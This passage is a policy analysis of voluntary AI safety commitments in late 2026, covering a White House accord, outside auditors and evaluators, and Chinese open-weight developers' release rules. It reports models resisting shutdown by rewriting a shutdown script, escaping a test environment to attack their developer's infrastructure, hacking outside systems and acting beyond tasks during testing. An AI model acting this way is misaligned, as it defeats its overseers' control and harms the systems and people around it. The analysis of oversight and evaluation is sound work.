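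The first layer is internal controls. The company monitors what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after deployment. The risks include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The company should also ensure that its models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. A developer that publishes weights can do all of this during training, but after release it can monitor only the copies it runs itself.

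The second layer is an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems they reveal. This may be new for some signatories, since Stelling and colleagues found in 2025 that seven of twelve published safety frameworks did not mention internal audits. But executives can ignore an internal team. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had brushed aside staff safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

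In the third layer, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working. This goes further than the 2023 White House commitments, which named nobody to check them. However, the auditor examines controls that the company designed itself, so a company with modest controls could pass.

The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company deals with what they find. At OpenAI, such a committee might have heard the staff's warnings directly instead of relying on the executives who dismissed them. The committee would still have had to act on the warnings, and directors also answer to investors who may want the model released.

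### What the accord leaves open

None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, specifies a test result that would stop a release. A company could discover an alarming ability, report it to its board and release the model anyway. The Seoul commitments do include a promise not to deploy a model whose risks are intolerable, although each company decides which risks count as intolerable.

The four layers also do not distinguish between open and closed models. At least four of the six signatories (Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI) publish the weights of some of their models. The accord presumably applies to those models if they count as frontier models, but many open-weight models do not.

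Timing is a bigger problem for open weights. The companies did not agree to wait for an auditor's assessment before releasing a model. If an auditor finds a faulty filter a month after launch, the company can repair it for every user of a closed service, but not in copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Many important open-weight developers did not sign the accord. They include the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.AI and Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model in early December. These companies were never likely to sign a White House document about American leadership in AI. But the French company Mistral did not sign either, nor did Microsoft, which publishes the Phi models and launched the July letter in favour of open weights. Even if all six signatories complied fully, Moonshot could still publish its next model without an audit.

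### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found no sign of an enforcement mechanism. Trump argued that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into" them, but the accord's third layer depends on outsiders doing so.

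He also said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse AI, but he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission. The omission matters because a signatory could be liable for deception, whatever the accord's own status, if it falsely told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls.

David Sacks, the White House adviser who had warned of regulatory capture in July, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu thought Sacks was treating the accord as "mission accomplished". Amodei, the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, was more cautious. He told reporters that the accord was only "a start", that AI had "very real risks" and that ways of addressing them were still under discussion. Zuckerberg also called the accord a start, in almost the same words.

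Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, was more critical. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Brookings Institution, 2026), he objected that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wanted legal liability, regulation, and changes to the competition that pushes developers into unsafe decisions.

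Wheeler's objection is hard to answer, because a company chooses its controls, its internal team, its auditor and presumably how much the auditor may examine. Sacks's praise was premature at best, since the companies had then accepted responsibility only on paper. Still, Amodei and Zuckerberg could both be right that the accord is a useful start, if something follows it.

The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but committed to them regardless. In September the threat of binding rules was fairly weak. Trump opposed federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made an earlier set of congressional proposals obsolete.

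By December the threat of legislation looked somewhat stronger. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Democrats were about to take control of Congress and that technology leaders were already presenting their ideas for AI laws. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates sent Congress an open letter asking for compulsory safety disclosures and a separate AI regulator. The companies therefore had more reason to show that a voluntary scheme could work.

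### The first deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. The administration's AI task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force and chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, was responsible for following it up. Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) reported that the task force formally adopted its charter in October. By then it had taken its first "action", which Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) reported was prompted by an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing.

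On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed a timetable, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The White House now listed SpaceX, whose AI business develops the Grok models, in place of xAI.

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
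| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

These promises, such as having an auditor by December 31, are much easier to check than the original text, although only the plan for technical controls has to be announced publicly. The last item is looser because the companies say only that they "will aim" for the committee to meet, in the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

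The timetable also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan points out, so a company could meet every deadline before an auditor had examined anything. According to 高, nobody had fully defined the "critical areas" in which the internal controls must monitor a model's behaviour. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that the consequences of missing one, if any, are unknown. Stan describes the pledges as voluntary, which seems more accurate.

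The order of the deadlines is also a little awkward, because companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need minimum standards for the auditor to apply. If a company uses that month to get the auditor's advice on the standards, they may well improve, but the auditor would then be judging controls it had helped design.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the signatories had meanwhile given outsiders unusually close access. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff of METR, the model-evaluation organisation, had access similar to its own employees'. In mid-November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had agreements with METR and three others: Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and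 Goodfire, which specialises in models' internal mechanisms.

Neither step was clearly a result of the accord. Amodei and Altman had both promised this kind of access in September, and the accord still had no deadlines when the two companies announced the steps.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| How much access | Similar to an employee's | A scope agreed with each organisation |
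| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | The assessors publish independently |
| Company's control over reports | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's arrangement looks stronger in depth, because assessors with general access can pursue any problem they find, while those with an agreed scope may have to stop when a problem extends beyond it. OpenAI's has more breadth, because four organisations with different skills are less likely to all miss the same problem. Anthropic also works with other evaluators, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

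Both arrangements are considerably better than OpenAI's for GPT-2 in 2019, which required research partners to get written approval to publish. They also go beyond the 2025 safety frameworks, none of which promised outside evaluators that they could publish without interference. The companies can still interfere to some extent by redacting reports, so the value of both arrangements depends a lot on how they use that power.

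#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November, METR, an outside assessor, used Anthropic's internal data to study how quickly the company's models were improving. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

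METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it understated this acceleration. This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and someone who read only that report would have underestimated how close the company was to it. METR's finding does not show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. A company can easily misjudge its own rate of progress, which is one reason to have outsiders measure it.

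Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met the threshold. It said it had based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic might have reached the same conclusion without METR's estimate, so the timing doesn't show that the estimate prompted it.

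Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up their research. This is a respectable reason, since a safety assessment that made the race faster would have little point. But it exposed a weakness in the arrangement, because readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot examine. The most valuable part of the arrangement is probably that Anthropic could not hide METR's conclusion.

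#### What this would mean for open weights

Both companies keep their most capable models closed. An assessor of an open-weight model would need to get access to it before release and test it after removing its safeguards, as an attacker would.

The right to delay a report would also matter more for open-weight models. If OpenAI asked an assessor to wait a month before publishing criticism of a closed model, it could use the month to fix the model. But the criticism would be useful mainly as a warning if the company released the weights during that month. An open-weight developer that adopted OpenAI's terms should therefore promise not to release a model's weights while it is delaying a report on that model.

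### Who audits the auditors?

The accord does not define an independent auditor. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that companies have no rules on who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

Desai discloses in the article that she runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of AI systems. Her company would benefit if the signatories had to hire firms like hers. Some of her suggestions, such as accreditation, would also favour established auditors over small research organisations. But the problem she describes is real, and people with nothing to sell have also run into it. SaferAI, for instance, had to disclose in its ranking of safety frameworks that it had helped one of the companies write its framework.

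She gives two examples of how an audit can go wrong. An auditor might have helped design the controls it is assessing, or it might agree to a narrow scope, find nothing wrong within it and issue a favourable report. Customers could easily mistake such a report for approval of the whole system.

A company that chooses its own auditor can also look for a lenient one. Suppose one in five qualified firms would accept a scope that leaves out the company's worst problem. If the company approaches five firms that decide independently, the chance that at least one will accept is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. The company could then hire that firm without having to bribe or threaten anybody.

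Desai's remedies would make this harder. She wants auditors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent reviews of their own work. Each report should also state what the auditor examined and what it left out. This would take little work and be especially useful, because readers would know not to treat a report as reassurance about biological misuse if the auditor had not tested for it.

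Desai argues that an assessment needs two kinds of expertise. Technical evaluators understand what models can do and how attackers might use them, while traditional auditors know how to test whether an organisation follows its own procedures. METR and Apollo Research have the first kind, but assessors under the accord mainly check whether a company's controls are working, which is closer to auditors' work. The experience of Responsible Care suggests that procedural audits alone would not be enough.

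Even a skilled and honest auditor may hesitate to criticise a company that can end its contract or its access. Anthropic compares METR's staff to bank examiners, but they lack the government backing that bank examiners have. METR can publish what it finds, and Anthropic could respond by not inviting it back. The accord lets the companies choose their assessors. One solution would be for a neutral body to choose them, as *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed in 2021 for early access to models.

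### The Dumfries House Principles

The last voluntary text of the year, the Dumfries House Principles, came from Britain. In September King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland, to consider whether they could agree on a set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts private discussions of international affairs, then led confidential talks on the wording. It published the principles at a Buckingham Palace reception on 4 December, the day after the White House set its deadlines (Ditchley, 2026).

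It is doubtful whether anyone signed the rules. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signatories. But Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the five-page document has no list of signatories, and Ditchley's announcement refers only to people who "contributed". These contributors included staff of those five companies and Amazon, as well as people from government, universities and charities. Ditchley also mentions "other major technology companies" without naming them. Helping to draft a text is a weaker commitment than signing it, and a company could later say that its employees had spoken only for themselves.

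The ten principles, which Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists in full, are very general. Some state that AI is "an essential engine of human progress", that it should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and that people should share its benefits and burdens fairly. Others concern the environment, work and education. According to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), the drafters also wanted developers to address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks".

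The explanations under each principle are more concrete. Faisal reports that humans must make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or freedom. If AI plays a part in a decision with serious effects on someone's medical care, court case or schooling, that person should also be able to appeal to a human. An outsider could check whether a hospital or court offered such an appeal, but neither is necessarily bound by a text that AI developers helped to write.

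The principle most relevant to open-weight safety is that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". A developer could take this as a reason to test a model before publishing it, to keep the weights private, or to do no more than it does already. As with a promise to release models responsibly, nobody could show that a company had broken it.

Ditchley did not intend the principles as regulation, and no body checks whether companies follow them. Thesis9 argues that critics will at least be able to quote them when a company falls short. This benefit is modest, and the White House's promises are better suited to it because they come with dates. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence, welcomed the principles. But he told the BBC that recent cyberattacks showed companies could not go on acting as though they alone decided what happens.

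John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said that putting the principles into practice would require someone to be accountable at every stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning. Engineers would also have to monitor the system and be able to step in when something goes wrong. The developer of an open-weight model can follow only the parts of this advice that apply before release.

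The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted a firmer agreement than the White House accord. Britain was about to take over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, and he hoped its leaders would ratify a global agreement on AI at their summit in Manchester in November 2027, though he warned that waiting until then would be too slow. China belongs to the G20, so such an agreement could cover the open-weight developers missing from the accord.

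## Conditions that open-weight developers set on their own releases, 2024 to 2026

Most of the leading open-weight developers missing from the White House accord are Chinese. In late 2026 several of them began to limit their own releases. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its training data, MiniMax postponed publishing the weights of its new model until it had finished safety tests, and DeepSeek wrote down the circumstances in which it would keep weights private.

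### A joint promise in China

By January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot had released open reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1 on a range of tests, according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025). In December 2024, China's AI Industry Alliance, a government-backed industry body, had published its AI Safety Commitments. Seventeen companies signed, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. Alibaba and DeepSeek were two of the most important open-weight developers that had not signed the Seoul commitments.

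The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect their data and infrastructure, disclose more about their models and support safety research. The original promises, which the alliance later revised, did not specify a test result that would stop a company from publishing weights, so a company could keep all of them and still publish a model that had produced alarming results.

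The promise to disclose more should have been the easiest for outsiders to check, but the early evidence was poor. In September 2025 Digitimes relayed a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its systems for severe risks. DeepSeek did not say what it had tested or when. Experts said that Beijing was alert to the dangers of AI, and that Chinese companies kept quiet about risks to avoid damaging market confidence. Private tests can still help a company make better decisions, but they don't alert anyone outside it to the risks.

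DeepSeek was more open a year later. It paid Concordia AI, the safety organisation that had worked with Z.AI on a risk framework, to assess one of its models. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed and ran the tests, that the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. These are better terms than OpenAI gave its research partners in 2019. But the assessment appeared in late November, and the model's name suggests a version from 13 August. If so, people had already been using the model for about three months.

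An assessor's results can depend on whether the model is run with its provider's filters. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in 40% of tests without the filters, and 12% with them, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down. The 40% figure is the relevant one for downloaded copies, which can be run without the filters.

### What a developer can do before release

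Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become if someone fine-tuned it for harmful uses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They fine-tuned the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web, and for hacking they trained it on security contests. In both areas, the fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk.

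This kind of test is especially useful for open weights because it doesn't rely on the model's trained refusals, which attackers can remove. However, it measures only what the testers could achieve with the methods they had. Attackers may have better training data and tools a year later, and the weights will still be available. The test also takes specialist staff and considerable computing power, so smaller developers may need outside help.

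Data filtering works differently, because it changes what the model learns. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested it in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, removing text related to biological threats from some of the training data. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

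A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it or that it found with a search tool. The models were also small by current standards. Results for Evo 2 were less encouraging. Further training efficiently restored what its developers had left out, which suggests that filtering may work better for some kinds of model than for others.

Filtering seems to be less effective against hacking. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web, the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, while its predecessor had scored 33%. The filtering reversed only about a sixth of the improvement. It doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, which may frustrate some attackers, but a model that scores 81% is still very capable at hacking.

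This is probably because hacking draws on ordinary programming skills. A developer can leave virus genomes out of the training data without making a model worse at writing emails, but leaving out everything that helps it find faults in software would also make it worse at programming. Customers want models that program well, so developers also have a commercial reason to limit what they remove.

Delaying the release of a model's weights does not change the weights themselves. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, and those 12 days gave it some chance to spot misuse or a serious fault. Microsoft would have benefited from even one extra day with WizardLM 2. A longer delay could give software companies time to fix flaws that the model had found, if somebody told them.

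Withholding the weights is the most durable measure, because nobody can fine-tune weights they do not have. It fails if someone steals the weights, and it gives up the benefits of publishing them. It also does not affect similar models from other developers.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. It reaffirmed that it would keep publishing weights, citing benefits such as research and outside scrutiny. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives one of the fullest accounts of the procedure.

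DeepSeek starts with four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. In each area, it assesses what the model can do, whether the model is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to do so.

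That distinction is useful for a hosted model, which keeps the tendencies its developer gave it. It is less reassuring for an open-weight model, because anyone can change the model's tendencies by fine-tuning it. For open-weight releases, DeepSeek should therefore give much more importance to what the model can do.

DeepSeek approves the release of weights separately from the hosted service. Before publishing weights, it must test the model in all four areas without the filters its hosted service uses. This is an improvement on Meta's 2025 framework, which did not require tests without safeguards. As reported, though, DeepSeek's test removes only the external filters. An attacker would also train away the model's refusals, so OpenAI's method better estimates the worst case.

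#### Three tiers

DeepSeek then compares the model with others in each area and assigns it to a tier.

| Tier | Ability in one risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual assessment, including tests without service filters |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval from the ethics committee |
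| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval from the ethics committee |

A red-line analysis examines how close the model's remaining risk is to a level that DeepSeek will not accept. The red lines come from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that there are five kinds of red line across the four areas. Each takes into account where people would use the model, who poses the threat and what the model would enable them to do.

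For L2 models, DeepSeek also prioritises safeguards that still work after release. This rule is sensible and should favour data filtering over filters on the company's own website.

DeepSeek will not go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Its options include pausing the release, switching to a different version of the model and removing the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

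#### An invented example

Suppose DeepSeek builds a model that matches the best closed model at cyberattacks but is weaker than the best open-weight model in chemistry and biology, which the policy treats as one area. The model is L3 in cyberattacks and L1 in chemistry and biology. Suppose it is also L1 in manipulation and loss of control.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek classifies each area separately instead of giving a model an overall ranking. L3 in any one area triggers the strictest condition. If a model reached L3 for cyberattacks, for example, DeepSeek would have to show a safety margin in that area before publishing the weights, even if the model did well in chemistry.

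DeepSeek might still offer the model through its website. It could also try to reduce the model's hacking ability and test it again. If it followed Moonshot's method and got a similar result, the model might fall from L3 to L2, which would still require a red-line analysis and the committee's approval.

#### Who decides

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts when it thinks they are needed. DeepSeek also separates the people who test models from those who manage releases, which should make it harder for a launch date to influence a test result.

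Still, DeepSeek's own staff make the final decision, including some from teams with an interest in releasing the model. They rely on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and ChinaTechNews notes that the company doesn't commit to publishing its full analyses of safety margins. Two careful committees could disagree about whether a margin was large enough, and outsiders would have little way to tell which was right.

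DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every release of a general-purpose model. In the card, DeepSeek must confirm that it assessed the model under the policy, summarise the results, including those of outside tests, and give the reasons for its decision. For open-weight models, the card appears at the same time as the weights, so readers' objections would come too late to prevent the release.

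DeepSeek's measures after release are weaker, as they are for any open-weight developer. The company says it will watch for news and research about its published models and accept reports of problems. It also says its licence and terms of use will cover the harms it has identified. But DeepSeek mainly uses the MIT licence, which has no list of forbidden uses, so any such restrictions would have to come from separate terms.

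On 4 December, the day after publication, 观察者网 noticed that the policy had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. DeepSeek's reason is unclear, and the removal doesn't show that it had abandoned the policy. Other people had saved copies, but a company that wants outsiders to rely on its rules should keep the current version where they can find it.

### When the bar moves

DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other companies have built, so a model can move to a lower tier without becoming any safer. For example, a model that scores 70 on a test of hacking ability could fall into a lower tier with the same score if DeepSeek considered publishing its weights at a later date.

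| Month | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Tier of the model that scores 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60 | 70 | L3 |
| March | 60 | 80 | L2 |
| July | 75 | 85 | L1 |

In January, DeepSeek must show a documented safety margin. By March, a competitor has released a better closed model, and the requirement is less strict, although nobody can download anything more dangerous than before. By July, another developer has released a stronger open-weight model, perhaps after very little testing, and DeepSeek no longer needs a red-line analysis at all. The least careful developer can lower the requirements for everyone who uses a rule like this.

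#### The case for counting only added risk

OpenAI's marginal-risk argument for gpt-oss also supports DeepSeek's rule. Keeping a weaker model private would deprive researchers and businesses of a useful tool, while an attacker could still download a stronger one. It would also penalise cautious developers for someone else's decision to release the stronger model.

The argument works best when the two models are close substitutes, but they may not be. The model with the lower score may be easier to fine-tune, or contain information about particular systems that the stronger model lacks. It may also be smaller and cheaper to run. MiniMax's M4, for example, has about 23 times as many weights as gpt-oss-120b, so a criminal with one graphics processor may have more use for gpt-oss-120b, the weaker model.

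The added risk from each release can also accumulate. If every new open-weight model increases the number of people able to carry out some attack by 5%, no single release looks very important, but 15 releases more than double that number. If each developer considers only the risk its own model adds, each can reasonably decide to publish.

DeepSeek has at least recognised this problem. When it estimates a risk, it records both the model's marginal contribution and the cumulative one. Its red lines also describe levels of danger rather than a rank among models, so a new release should not move them. But whether a model gets a red-line analysis still depends on the comparison with other models. L1 models do not need one, even when everyone has already published something dangerous.

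DeepSeek could fix this fairly easily by requiring the analysis for any model above a set level of ability, whatever its competitors have done. This would be more expensive, and DeepSeek would have to revise the level as tests improved. It could still decide that publishing the model added little risk, but only after examining the danger, and it could not skip the analysis by pointing to someone else's model.

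One advantage of comparing a model with others, rather than setting a fixed level, is that a developer can usually tell whether its model is better. Nobody knows exactly how capable a model must be before it could help someone cause a catastrophe. A model that can do something new deserves the extra attention that the L3 tier provides, but the lack of a new capability is a poor reason to examine a model less closely.

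### Limits at MiniMax and Alibaba

MiniMax announced its M4 model on the same day as DeepSeek's policy. TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) reports that the model has 2.74 trillion weights and uses 66 billion of them for each token. MiniMax describes it as the most intelligent model it has trained. People could use it through the company's own services but could not yet download it.

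According to TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, MiniMax plans to publish the model's weights after internal and outside safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks. It has also reduced some of the public version's cybersecurity abilities. A separate Cyber edition will go only to approved security research institutions.

MiniMax had good reason to be careful. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that, according to the company, M4 broke modern cryptographic schemes during training and tests. These schemes had passed peer review and had no publicly reported breaks. The company said the model also found and repaired many serious flaws in widely used kinds of open-source software, and combined flaws to escape from a test environment and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax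 then strengthened its defences.

MiniMax has promised more than DeepSeek in one respect, because it said before publishing the weights that outsiders would test the model. This is a considerable change for a company that had signed the Seoul commitments without publishing a safety framework. MiniMax plans to publish the weights after the tests, but it is unclear who the testers are, whether they can publish their findings, or what result, if any, would lead MiniMax to keep the weights private.

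The value of reducing M4's hacking ability depends on how MiniMax did it. Trained refusals would be easy to undo. If MiniMax removed the relevant training data, the change should last longer, but Moonshot's experience suggests that a good deal of ability would remain. The model's size and running costs give some extra protection.

M4 is also an example of how one developer's release can change what another's conditions allow. *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reports that the model leads open-weight models on 27 of 30 tests, with Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead on the other three. It remains well behind the best closed models on some programming tests, scoring 44.0 on one where the leading closed model scored 73.3. Once MiniMax publishes the weights, M4 may become the strongest open-weight model in one or more of DeepSeek's risk areas. DeepSeek could then release a slightly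 weaker model as L1.

Alibaba went further with Qwen4-Max, which it launched in mid-November without publishing the weights. It is unclear how much safety influenced this decision. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent had announced measures to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models because of the risks of open release. But Alibaba had kept earlier Max models closed, including Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, when there was less concern about hacking. It can charge for access to its best model while smaller open models attract developers to its products. In early December it published the weights of one of these smaller models, Qwen4-35B-A3B.

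Alibaba's decision to withhold Qwen4-Max prevents misuse of downloaded copies, whatever the company's motive. The motive matters more for predicting what Alibaba will do next. A company that withholds a model to earn money may publish it when a competitor releases something better for free, while one acting out of caution might wait.

### Why they acted at about the same time

Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and DeepSeek all took these steps within about six weeks. There is no public evidence of an agreement between them, though they might have coordinated. Moonshot published its weights after 12 days, MiniMax delayed, Alibaba withheld its largest model, and DeepSeek set conditions for future releases. Companies that had agreed on a common policy would probably have acted more alike.

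The companies may not have needed an agreement, because they read the same research and can hire the same assessors. Concordia AI, for example, co-wrote the red lines that DeepSeek uses, assessed one of DeepSeek's models and helped Z.AI with its framework. This spreads expertise quickly, but one organisation's mistakes could affect several developers. DeepSeek also pays Concordia for some of this work, which is another reason to want assessments from others.

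Shared fear is a good explanation for at least part of what happened. MiniMax's own model had attacked the company's infrastructure. American developers were becoming more cautious in the same weeks, even though they do not answer to Beijing and mostly keep their best models closed. According to 刘, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Developers in both countries were seeing rapid progress in hacking, which very likely worried them.

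Some of the evidence also fits a commercial motive. While MiniMax tests M4, anyone who wants to use the model has to pay MiniMax or use one of its products, so a short delay costs the company little and may earn it money. But this motive alone doesn't explain why Moonshot made its model worse at a test on which it had scored 90.5%, or why MiniMax announced findings that could alarm its customers.

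Pressure from Beijing is plausible but hard to demonstrate. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's leaders give AI companies more freedom when they think the country is technologically behind and reassert control when they feel strong. Chinese companies had the best open-weight models by December 2026, so this pattern would lead us to expect tighter control. MiniMax plans to offer the unrestricted version of M4's cyber abilities only to institutions in China, according to Ma, which suits the government's interests whether or not officials asked for it. The Global Times presents the companies' caution as evidence that they are responsible, so officials evidently do not mind the attention.

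None of this shows that the government ordered the restrictions. If it had, other Chinese developers, including those with less capable models, would probably adopt similar rules within a few months. Companies would also find it harder to drop the restrictions when they became expensive, so the restrictions would be more reliable than a voluntary promise, but outsiders would have even less influence over them.

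Foreign governments are another likely influence, at least on DeepSeek. Its four risk areas closely match the main systemic risks in the European code of practice: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek did not sign the code, but the duties behind it can still apply to DeepSeek's models, and a written risk policy would help the company meet them. American officials had also threatened to restrict Chinese open-weight models during the July 2026 dispute. A public policy on dangerous releases gives DeepSeek's customers an argument against such restrictions.

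These explanations are compatible, and the companies may well have had different motives. How they handle a model that fails their release conditions will be a better guide to their commitment. So far, DeepSeek has not announced withholding any weights under its policy. 刘 doubts that companies will strictly follow safety promises they wrote themselves when those promises conflict with commercial interests, and the history of voluntary commitments supports that doubt.

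### How much time restraint can buy

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability. If a closed model gains a new hacking ability on 1 January, a model with the same ability would probably be available to download between early May and early August.

A four-month gap gives defenders enough time to repair many serious flaws in software with active maintainers. It helps a hospital or factory less if it depends on old equipment and updates it once a year. The gap would also help much less in biology, where defences take longer to produce.

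The gap exists partly because closed developers keep their weights private and partly because open-weight developers have not caught up. If an open-weight developer matched the best closed model at hacking and published the weights, defenders would lose the whole delay at once. DeepSeek's L3 rule is the most valuable part of its policy because it applies to this kind of release.

One developer's restraint may gain much less than four months, because others can publish similar models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about a month before MiniMax announced M4, and the two models seem fairly close in general ability. If MiniMax kept M4 private, Moonshot or DeepSeek might publish something comparable soon. The leading open-weight developers could gain considerably more time if they all withheld their weights, and there are still few enough of them for that to be possible.

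The pace of closed development also affects the gap. If Anthropic and its closest competitors slipped two months and open-weight developers stayed on schedule, a gap of four to seven months would shrink to two to five. DeepSeek's rule would partly compensate, because more of its models would match the leading closed ones and face the strictest tier, L3. If the closed developers speed up instead, DeepSeek's models are less likely to reach L3, so it can publish more dangerous weights under looser conditions just when defenders face the most new threats.
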